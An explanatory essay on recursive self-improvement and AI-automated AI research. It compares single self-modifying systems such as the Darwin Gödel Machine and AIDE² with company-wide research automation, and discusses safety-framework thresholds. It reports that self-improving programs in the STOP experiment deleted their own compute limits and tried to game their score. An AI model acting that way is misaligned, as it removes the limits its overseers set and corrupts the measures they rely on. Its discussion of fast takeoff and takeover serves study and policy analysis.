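# Single-Model Self-Improvement and the Automation of AI Research in Frontier Safety Frameworks

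## Two pictures of AI improving AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own systems to help build the next ones. If better systems speed up this work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) starts from Good's argument and asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) refers to. People use the phrase to mean at least two things. One is a single system that rewrites itself and grows more capable. The other is a workforce of AI systems that takes over the work of human research teams, first in one company and then across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,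 three of the leading developers, have published safety policies that address AI's role in AI research, and a company writing such a policy has to decide which kind of improvement to look for.

### A program that edits itself, and a company full of agents

In the first picture, a program left running overnight improves itself. It tries out changes to its own code, tests each changed copy and keeps the best one. The company Weco AI ran something close to this for eight days. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which works on AI agents. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, helped by ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. AIDE² rewrites this software, which is called the *scaffold* or, by some engineers, the harness.

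In each round, an outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The rewritten agent works through a set of AI engineering problems on a fixed dollar budget, so that it cannot score higher simply by spending more. Its grade is its average score on hidden test data, and the rewrite is kept only if that grade beats the previous best. Seven of the 99 proposals were kept, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

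Two details complicate this picture. The language models inside the scaffold never changed. The outer agent, which proposed the rewrites, was the engineers' own agent for the whole run, so the program doing the editing was closely related to the program being edited but not identical to it. When the team later used one of the new agents as the outer agent, it kept producing accepted improvements, but noise and cost kept the team from establishing whether it edited any better than the engineers' version. Automatic edits made the agent better at its tasks, but there is much weaker evidence that they also made it better at editing, which recursive self-improvement requires.

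The second picture is a company in which thousands of agents write code, run experiments and watch over training runs, while a smaller number of people choose the direction. It doesn't require any program to rewrite itself. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already works partly this way. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher's agent use came to more than $600 a day at the company's public prices. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The division of labour looks similar at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into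 its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work.

### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts with data, which includes text, computer code and other material for the model to learn from, as well as exercises whose answers a program can check. Engineers write the software that feeds this data to a large number of chips and keeps the chips working together. Researchers test ideas on smaller models before the expensive training run, then use the ideas that work to train the large model.

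Those experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between that year and 2026. (The yardstick is how well a model predicts text, which leaves out much of what people now want from one.)

During the main training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make the next predictions slightly better. The developer then trains the model further. Salvaggio describes one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem with a checkable answer. When it succeeds, the next stage of training makes it more likely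 to produce that kind of text. Mathematics and programming suit this method well, which helps explain why models have improved so much at writing code. Finally, the developer evaluates what the model can do and whether it behaves safely, and uses the results in the next round of experiments. All of these steps use *compute*, the processing power for training models, running them and performing experiments.

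AI systems can help at each of these points, though not equally. They can sort training data, write the software, run the small experiments, watch a training run for faults and grade other models' answers. The research group Epoch AI divides the work into more than sixty tasks, in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

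OpenAI used the same list to sort what its agents produce. Every category of work grew between January and August 2026, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. It is hard to say how much that gap slows the whole process. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can delay the rest, so a company may write code several times faster without producing better models at the same pace.

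### Three questions that separate the pictures

The two scenes differ first in what improves. In the AIDE² run, a scaffold improved. A model's weights can also be improved. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview in Chinese, covers an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly. The model kept improving for eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or were damaged.

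*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a project in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a coding agent work for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. The agent itself became no more capable, because it was improving a different, much simpler model. If that model had been a full replacement for the agent, this would have been successor-building, in which an AI system designs and trains the system that replaces it. A method that many developers adopt differs from both cases because it advances the technology as a whole.

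Accounts of AI improving AI also differ on whether one system does the improving or many systems and people do it together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement need not involve an AI rewriting itself. It can run through a whole research arrangement of agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses "self" broadly, to mean only that the process refers back to itself. On that reading, a company could be the self. Salvaggio takes a narrower view. Every automated loop depends on some signal that stands in for human judgement, and Salvaggio argues that a model cannot yet produce signals of equal quality for all the parts of its own development. Where a person still supplies the judgement, it seems misleading to credit the loop to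 the machine alone.

Finally, the pictures differ in *the unit over which the effect is measured*. Weco measured one agent before and after. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, measured a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With models from all developers in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower number, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Both concern Anthropic, so the 1.4 should not be read as a speed for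 the industry. It would take separate measurements to find out whether rivals have sped up, or whether the best model available anywhere improves faster than it used to.

The table sets four kinds of improvement against the three questions.

| | What improves | Who does the improving | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system self-improvement | The system's own code, weights or methods | That same system | One system, before and after |
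| Successor-building | A new, separate system that replaces the old one | An AI system that does the design and training itself | One generation of models to the next |
| Research automation within a company | The company's models and its methods for making them | Many AI systems, with people directing | One company's pace of progress |
| Research automation across the industry | The technology as a whole | AI systems and people in many organisations | The best models from any developer |

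There is no sharp line between the rows. When Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to train the next Claude, that is research automation, because people choose the goals and judge the results. If people no longer took any part in the design and training, the same activity would be successor-building. The older Claude would remain unchanged in both cases.

### One label for all of them

People use "recursive self-improvement" for every row of the table. In a 2026 note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two researchers at METR, categorized the competing definitions. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback is required. Some, including Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any feedback. Others require enough for super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.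 *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for full autonomy, meaning an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) is a longer survey, covering definitions from Good's article to the summer of 2026, some of which don't fit together well. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, applied it to a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. Clark gives two definitions, which fall in different rows of the table. The "maximalist" one is a system smart enough to design its successor autonomously, and the "prosaic" one is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

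Using the term loosely can make compatible statements seem contradictory. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's remark that AI was contributing to faster AI research, and reported that early signs were already visible. A month later, Anthropic published the stricter definition and stated that it was "not there yet". Both statements can be true because they rely on different definitions. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sides with the stricter usage. In the TechCrunch article *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), she distinguishes using AI tools for research from the classic definition, in which the process needs no humans at all.

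METR's sorting leaves out a disagreement about what changes, which has little to do with the strength of the feedback. Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the term first meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on, with insight into how that algorithm works. Today's models lack that insight, and Lermen considers automated research a different process with slower feedback, even if it also leads to rapid progress. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) also ties the term to a single system, but requires only that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version in later work. AIDE² nearly meets that definition, and fully meets it if the outer agent counts as part of the system. It does not meet Favaro and Clark's definition, because it produced no new model. Anthropic's faster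 progress counts as recursive self-improvement for Karpathy, but not for Toner or Lermen.

Whitfill and Cunningham avoid RSI as a technical term. They and their co-authors instead ask whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to speed it up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

### What a threshold catches

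A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability or effect that triggers safeguards under the framework.

OpenAI's restrictions on a model called Astra are an example from outside AI research. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI began to require higher-security research environments for it. Over the following week, computing capacity for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop, and OpenAI thinks researchers had moved some of their work to models outside the restriction. Restricting a model is a sensible response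 to a danger like hacking, which comes with that particular model. The speed of a company's research isn't tied to a particular model in the same way, so this kind of safeguard might hardly affect it.

Anthropic has a threshold for the speed of AI progress itself. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research by AI be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concludes from that assessment that the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

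What a framework's writers notice depends on which picture they have in mind. If Anthropic had written its threshold around a model that edits its own weights, a doubling of the company's pace of progress would not have triggered it, however much of the doubling came from AI. A threshold on pace, in turn, can miss a single system improving itself. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days without human direction, and this would not have shown up in any measure of how fast frontier models improve.

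## The view that self-improvement means one system changing itself

The case for watching a single system rests mainly on the work of three people. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why a mind that rewrites its own workings would differ from anything in human history. Researchers have since built programs that change themselves, so experiments can now test parts of the case.

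### Good's argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote largely about the brain. He expected the first "ultraintelligent" machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that people would have to understand human thought better before they could design one. The argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes them and fills in the reasoning between them in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). It runs roughly as follows:

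1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.

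If each machine designs the best machine it can, the result is a series of increasingly intelligent machines. The fourth step is that people were able to design the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that surpasses the best human designers could also design one better than itself.

Chalmers also gives a more cautious version with three premises: AI will reach the human level, then exceed every person, and then exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence is one thing that can be compared across systems. Chalmers distinguishes intelligence from speed, so a machine that does the same thinking twice as fast does not count as more intelligent.

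Even if all of this holds, the total improvement might be small. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, yet the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. Runaway improvement also requires that the steps not shrink too quickly, and Good does not state this condition in his few sentences.

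Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. His argument therefore describes a chain of separate systems, not a machine that rewrites itself, although whether a successor counts as the same system is disputed. Yudkowsky contributed much more than Good to the idea of one program rewriting its own code.

### Rewriting the algorithm one runs on

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a series of online posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky predicted that at some point a single AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours, an event he called "FOOM". He began his argument by distinguishing the levels at which something can improve.

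An engineer designing a bridge is working on a particular problem, at what Yudkowsky calls the object level. The engineer uses knowledge, such as the theory of gravity, that earlier people found with the help of "metaknowledge", meaning discoveries about how to discover things. Science is the main example of metaknowledge. All of this depends on the algorithms that the brain's circuitry carries out, which Yudkowsky calls the cognitive level. Natural selection built that circuitry, and he calls the building process the "metacognitive" level.

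People have greatly improved their bridges, their knowledge and their methods, and progress in each has helped the others. Farming, for example, fed more people and let some of them specialise in invention. But human brains have stayed much the same over the last ten thousand years. Yudkowsky thought that people underrate how much the brain's circuitry contributes because they cannot observe it in themselves. He suggested looking at a chimpanzee to see what happens when the circuitry is different.

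By contrast, an AI could improve the code it thinks with. Suppose a programmer asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm. If the AI finds a better one, it can install it and use its improved memory on the next problem, which may be another part of its own code. The AI's work is then also the process that shapes its thinking. A civilisation that invents better tools doesn't improve itself in this way, because its tools leave the brain unchanged.

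Yudkowsky uses a bond to illustrate the effect of closing a loop. If the owner spends the interest each year, total returns grow in a straight line, *y = mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* the time. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, and the returns grow exponentially. He uses these equations to argue that trends from a period without the loop are a poor guide to a period with it, though he does not think such equations could describe a self-improving AI.

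A system that can improve itself won't necessarily undergo an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of programs that stalled. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can optimise itself and run perhaps 50% faster, but a second pass brings no further gain. EURISKO, an early AI program, changed some of its own rules of thumb and used the improved rules to make a few more changes before it stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either level off quickly or improve explosively. For it to improve at a steady, moderate pace, the returns would have to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

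His evidence that returns need not diminish too fast comes from evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and tries only small changes to what already exists, yet it went from the first primitive brains to human ones without any visible slowdown. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they did not take a thousand times as many genes to build. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns a single search process working on animals, and software may not offer the same supply of improvements. Hanson doubted that the new loop differed in kind from earlier innovations that had opened up new ways to grow.

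Early experiments cannot easily refute Yudkowsky's account. He expected that an immature AI left to improve itself would stall almost at once, and that human programmers would have to push it along until it was good enough to carry on alone. A system that levels off therefore fits the account, because one can always say the system was too immature. Sustained, moderate progress in a system that rewrites its own thinking would be stronger evidence against the account.

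### A program that waits for proof

Yudkowsky does not explain in his posts how an AI would determine whether a change to its code was an improvement. Schmidhuber had proposed an exact answer five years earlier in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with a program *p* that has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can use any existing method, even a poor one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to *p*. Since the searcher is part of *p*, it can also look for improvements to itself.

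**The utility function.** The machine needs a measure of success. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward that it can expect from the present until the end of its life:

*u(s, Env) = E [ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]*

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r* the reward at each time step and *T* the last step. *E* is the expected value, given the machine's information about how its environment behaves. The function also accounts for computation time, because the machine could otherwise use that time to earn reward.

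The proof searcher works from axioms that the designer has written into *p*. These axioms describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what produces reward, what is known about the environment, the utility function, and the text of *p* itself. A program can contain the instructions for printing itself, so including the text of *p* is not circular. From these axioms, the searcher tries to build both a new piece of code and a proof that switching to it would yield higher utility.

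**The rule for rewriting.** The machine may switch only when it has proved a statement of this form:

*u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)*

It then hands control to the new code, which may replace all of *p*, including the proof searcher. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A proof therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The proof also accounts for the change's effect on later changes, so the design needs no separate program for improving the improver. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the old one's standards.

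One limit on this design comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, and the machine has to skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber is not much troubled by this because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either. That argument seems too quick, because engineers often adopt unproven improvements after testing them.

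In practice the search takes far too long for any computer. The searcher tries out small proof-writing programs and gives each one running time in proportion to a starting probability, which is lower for longer programs. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, all equally likely, and the program that finds the proof is 50 instructions long. Its starting probability is 1 in 10^50, so the search could take on the order of 10^50 times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal in a technical sense, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

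Some proofs should be much easier than others. The machine only has to show which of two options is better, without calculating the value of either, and it may not be hard to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worthwhile. An early improvement of this kind could also speed up later searches, although the original, slow searcher has to find the first proof.

Present-day AI adds another problem, because nobody can write down axioms from which to derive how a large language model will react to a new tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe as an example a programming agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the developer trained the underlying model, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their system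 try out each change instead of requiring a proof that it would help.

### Systems that test their changes

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this kind of self-improvement with a language model. The researchers started with a short program, called an improver, that takes another program, prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a set of practice problems, and used the best one for the next round.

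The practice problem was a puzzle in which a program has to infer a hidden rule from strings of ones and zeros, some of them wrongly labelled. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. The researchers also compared a good improver from the fourth round with the original on five problems that had not been used to develop it. The new improver did better on all five. On a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21.2 per cent with the original improver to 75.1 per cent with the new one, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent.

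Zelikman and colleagues say that their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement because it rewrote only the scaffold and never changed GPT-4 itself. The researchers chose the problems, the scoring method and the number of rounds, and they ran too few rounds to show whether the gains would have levelled off. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the scores fell as the rounds went on.

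The experiment also shows why it matters who controls the score. At first, the researchers wrote the limits on computing use into the improver's own instructions. Later versions of the improver deleted those limits, and some tried to game the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built two years later, is a programming agent that edits its own code. It begins with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. If the new version still works and can edit code, the system tests it and adds it to the archive. The system is more likely to pick high-scoring agents, especially those with few descendants, but every agent in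 the archive has some chance.

The scores came from SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming tasks that people had created for other purposes. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot set, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. Many of the changes would have occurred to a human engineer, such as viewing part of a file rather than all of it, making several attempts at a task, and having a model pick the best attempt. Neither the model's weights nor the procedure that maintained the archive and chose the parents changed.

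The most useful comparison for the argument about self-improvement is a run in which the first, simple agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not use their new skills in the next round of edits. This version made progress at first but tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. Another version, which had no archive and always edited its latest self, also did worse than the full system because one bad change made every later change harder.

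Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best commercial agents of the time.

Neither of these systems changes the model's weights. Zelikman and colleagues describe an older way to do so, which is to have a model write out its reasoning on many problems, discard the attempts that end in wrong answers and train the model on the rest. Self-adapting language models (SEAL), a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2025, give the model more control over its training. The model writes its own training examples, further training on them changes its weights, and a reward for good results after that training teaches it to write more useful examples. People still supply the training algorithm and the tests that determine the reward.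 In the Self-Rewriting experiment, the model went further and edited its weights directly.

Most of the newer systems modify the scaffold, and several change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers several of these systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses which agents to build on, using a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task instead of between rounds. Gödel Agent, which is somewhat older, replaces parts of its own program while running. It comes closest of these systems to Yudkowsky's phrase about an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM", although it rewrites the code around a language model, not the model itself.

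Hyperagents, another 2026 system, also allows changes to the procedure that produces the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents and Gödel Agent with improvements across several domains. Being able to change that procedure makes both systems closer in design to Schmidhuber's machine than the Darwin Gödel Machine is, although they use tests instead of the proofs he required.

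### How well the experiments support the argument

These results support a modest version of Good's third step: programs can redesign part of a machine better than people had. AIDE² outscored its engineers' own agent. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent far surpassed Aider, a programming assistant that its human developer had tested against those same tasks for over a year. But these programs beat human designers in only one kind of work, on one part of the system. Good's first premise requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, and these results don't bear on whether such a machine will exist.

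The fifth step needs improvements that make further improvements easier. The comparison run without self-improving editors is the best evidence for this, because the two versions differed in whether the editor itself got better. Zhang and colleagues could expect this effect because editing one's own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at changing itself. The assumption is reasonable for a programming agent, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on other problems need not be better at improving itself. The AIDE² team could not tell whether its improved agent was a better editor.

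The fixed model probably limits how far the system can improve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried their best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks. The original simple agent solved only 19 per cent with the same model. The improved scaffold therefore helped a great deal, and it helped more with a better model, which Anthropic had developed outside the loop.

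In Yudkowsky's scheme, a rule such as "make several attempts and compare them" is metaknowledge, a method for using the intelligence one already has. The language model's weights are the closest equivalent to the brain's circuitry. On that reading, the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine resemble a scientist who invents better methods more than a mind that rewires itself, so their results provide little evidence about such rewiring, which is what he thought was new. Experiments that change the weights are a better test. So far their gains are real but small, and much too short-lived to show whether the process levels off or accelerates.

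The experiments support Yudkowsky on one point, that a system has to be good enough before self-modification helps. GPT-4 improved its scaffold while GPT-3.5 made it worse, and in the Self-Rewriting experiment only the largest model benefited. This is evidence of a threshold below which a system damages itself or fails to improve. Whether there is a second, higher threshold beyond which improvement runs away is a separate question.

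### Whether a system has to understand itself

A more basic objection to applying Yudkowsky's account to today's AI is that the models lack the insight into their own workings that he imagined. Lermen gives the example of a model that notices its working memory is too small for research. Yudkowsky's AI would enlarge that memory. A language model might make the same diagnosis but not know which of its weights to change, and a human engineer looking at a copy of the weights would be in much the same position.

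One reply is that self-improvement is possible without insight, because a system can search for improvements without understanding them. Natural selection did so, and Yudkowsky's own evidence from evolution depends on it. Ordinary training adjusts billions of weights although nobody knows what most of them do. The Darwin Gödel Machine found useful changes by testing them and keeping the versions that worked.

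Self-improvement is slower without insight, which Yudkowsky describes as knowledge about the structure of a problem that lets one skip most of the search. A system without it has to generate many candidates and test each one, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did for two weeks to produce 80 new agents. Changes to a large model's weights could take even more work to check, because a change that helps with mathematics might harm something the test doesn't cover. Yudkowsky's forecast of a takeoff within weeks or hours relied heavily on the system having insight into how to improve itself, and trial and error gives much less reason to expect that speed.

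Lermen adds that a system that understood itself might know how its preferences were encoded and could take care to preserve them through each change. A system working by trial and error couldn't be sure that its preferences would survive. Its successors might learn to exploit flaws in their training exercises, and the process could go wrong. Lermen still expects self-transparent systems to arrive eventually, perhaps because automated researchers discover designs that are easier to interpret.

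Until then, the search works much the same whether the AI is changing its own weights or another model's. An AI that improves models by running experiments can run the same experiments on a different model, and so can a thousand copies of it working in parallel.

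## The view that research is automated task by task across teams and companies

Some writers expect AI to improve AI mainly through many systems, tools and people each speeding up part of the work. A thousand copies of an AI running experiments in parallel are more like a research department than a mind rewriting itself. The engineer Eric Drexler has developed this view most fully. Hanson defended a version of it against Yudkowsky in 2008, and the policy writer Dean Ball described in 2026 how it might happen inside the leading AI companies.

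### Improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats research and development (R&D) as a collection of tasks that people can examine and automate one at a time. He argues that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, step by step, including the parts of AI research that people still do.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which anyone who doubts that AI will ever have good research judgement will reject. It also doesn't specify when tasks will be automated or which will be automated first. Drexler counts this as a strength, because the conclusion then holds whatever the technology turns out to be. His examples from the time were modest: programs that searched for good training settings, better rules for adjusting weights and better network designs. People still had to define what each program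 searched through, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time.

This process has no obvious role for a self-transforming agent. Developing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and designing a chip are separate jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Drexler calls such agents "products—not components" of AI development. A company with good enough tools could build one, but it doesn't need one to get the tools. Putting all the research inside a single agent wouldn't save effort either, because the agent would have to do all the same jobs, and its engineers would also have to make it work as a coherent whole and act on its own.

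Self-driving cars show the alternative. A fleet can send data from millions of miles of driving a day to a central service, which trains an upgraded version, tests it and sends it out, so every car improves without modifying itself. Drexler also recommends this arrangement, because developers can test a fixed product before they release it. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends a related approach, in which people and AI systems do research together, and predicts that this would be easier to steer than direct self-improvement.

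Drexler expects the feedback loops to tighten as more tasks can be automated, and sees no obvious limit to the pace. He thinks people could guide and monitor basic research from outside its fastest loop, and reserve their closest attention for the resulting products.

Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives a historical example. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each family of models, which was slow and error-prone. The software library Theano and its successors did the mathematics automatically, and many more people could then build networks. Drexler calls this a reduction in friction. Each such tool speeds up research and makes more ambitious projects worth trying, some of which produce better tools.

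### Why Engelbart's team didn't take over the world

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project, proposed in 1962, to use computer tools to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show an audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate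 across a large community of people who build and use the tools. Yudkowsky thought instead that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough.

Hanson then distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small features that developers can add or swap. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share enough standards to exchange it, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A single project could pull far ahead only if it found a dense series of powerful architectural insights, and Hanson saw no evidence of such a series in AI research. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he still considered far too little for a takeover.

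Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, because each would store its concepts in what amounts to a different language. Both sides have since proved partly right. Developers usually can't move weights between models with different designs, but models exchange text and code easily, and their developers share data, software and training methods.

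Hanson's argument is about who gets ahead, and it leaves open how fast the group advances. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outpace each other than that they won't collectively outpace people.

### A laboratory with more agents than people

Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, describes research being automated inside a few companies. Ball expected each leading laboratory's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents.

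Ball illustrates the effect with an imaginary laboratory of 1,000 technical staff, where 800 work on small gains within the current approach to AI, such as cleaner data or faster training software, and 200 look for new approaches. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that these small gains add up to roughly a fourfold improvement in efficiency each year at a single company. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as many gains, the yearly factor would be 40. Ball thinks this is unlikely because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the gains that were practical to use. Automation might then only double the factor to 8, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8.

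The effect on the other 200 is harder to guess. Ball thought that models were still poor at coming up with interesting hypotheses, but that a researcher with a good idea could now have many automated junior researchers test every variation of it. Some new approaches would need data from the physical world, which automated research cannot supply.

Ball and Drexler describe much the same division of labour, but Drexler spreads it across the whole field, with no centre, while Ball puts it almost entirely inside a few companies that work in private. Ball also writes of agents that build the next versions of themselves, a phrase closer to Good than to Drexler. Hanson's small insights come from a wide community, so he would expect a company to lose something by closing itself off. The laboratory Ball describes might make up for that loss with a large enough community of agents inside it.

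### The work, phase by phase

One experiment can illustrate Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. Suppose a company wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from its training data would produce a better model.

- *Decide:* a research lead weighs this idea against others and gives it a share of the company's compute.
- *Design:* a researcher plans a fair test, perhaps two small models that differ only in their data.
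- *Build:* an engineer writes the code that finds and removes the duplicates.
- *Run:* someone watches both training runs, catches problems as they emerge and gets a faulty run back on course.
- *Analyse:* the team works out whether the better score came from the data or from chance.
- *Communicate:* someone writes a memo on whether to use the method in the next large model.

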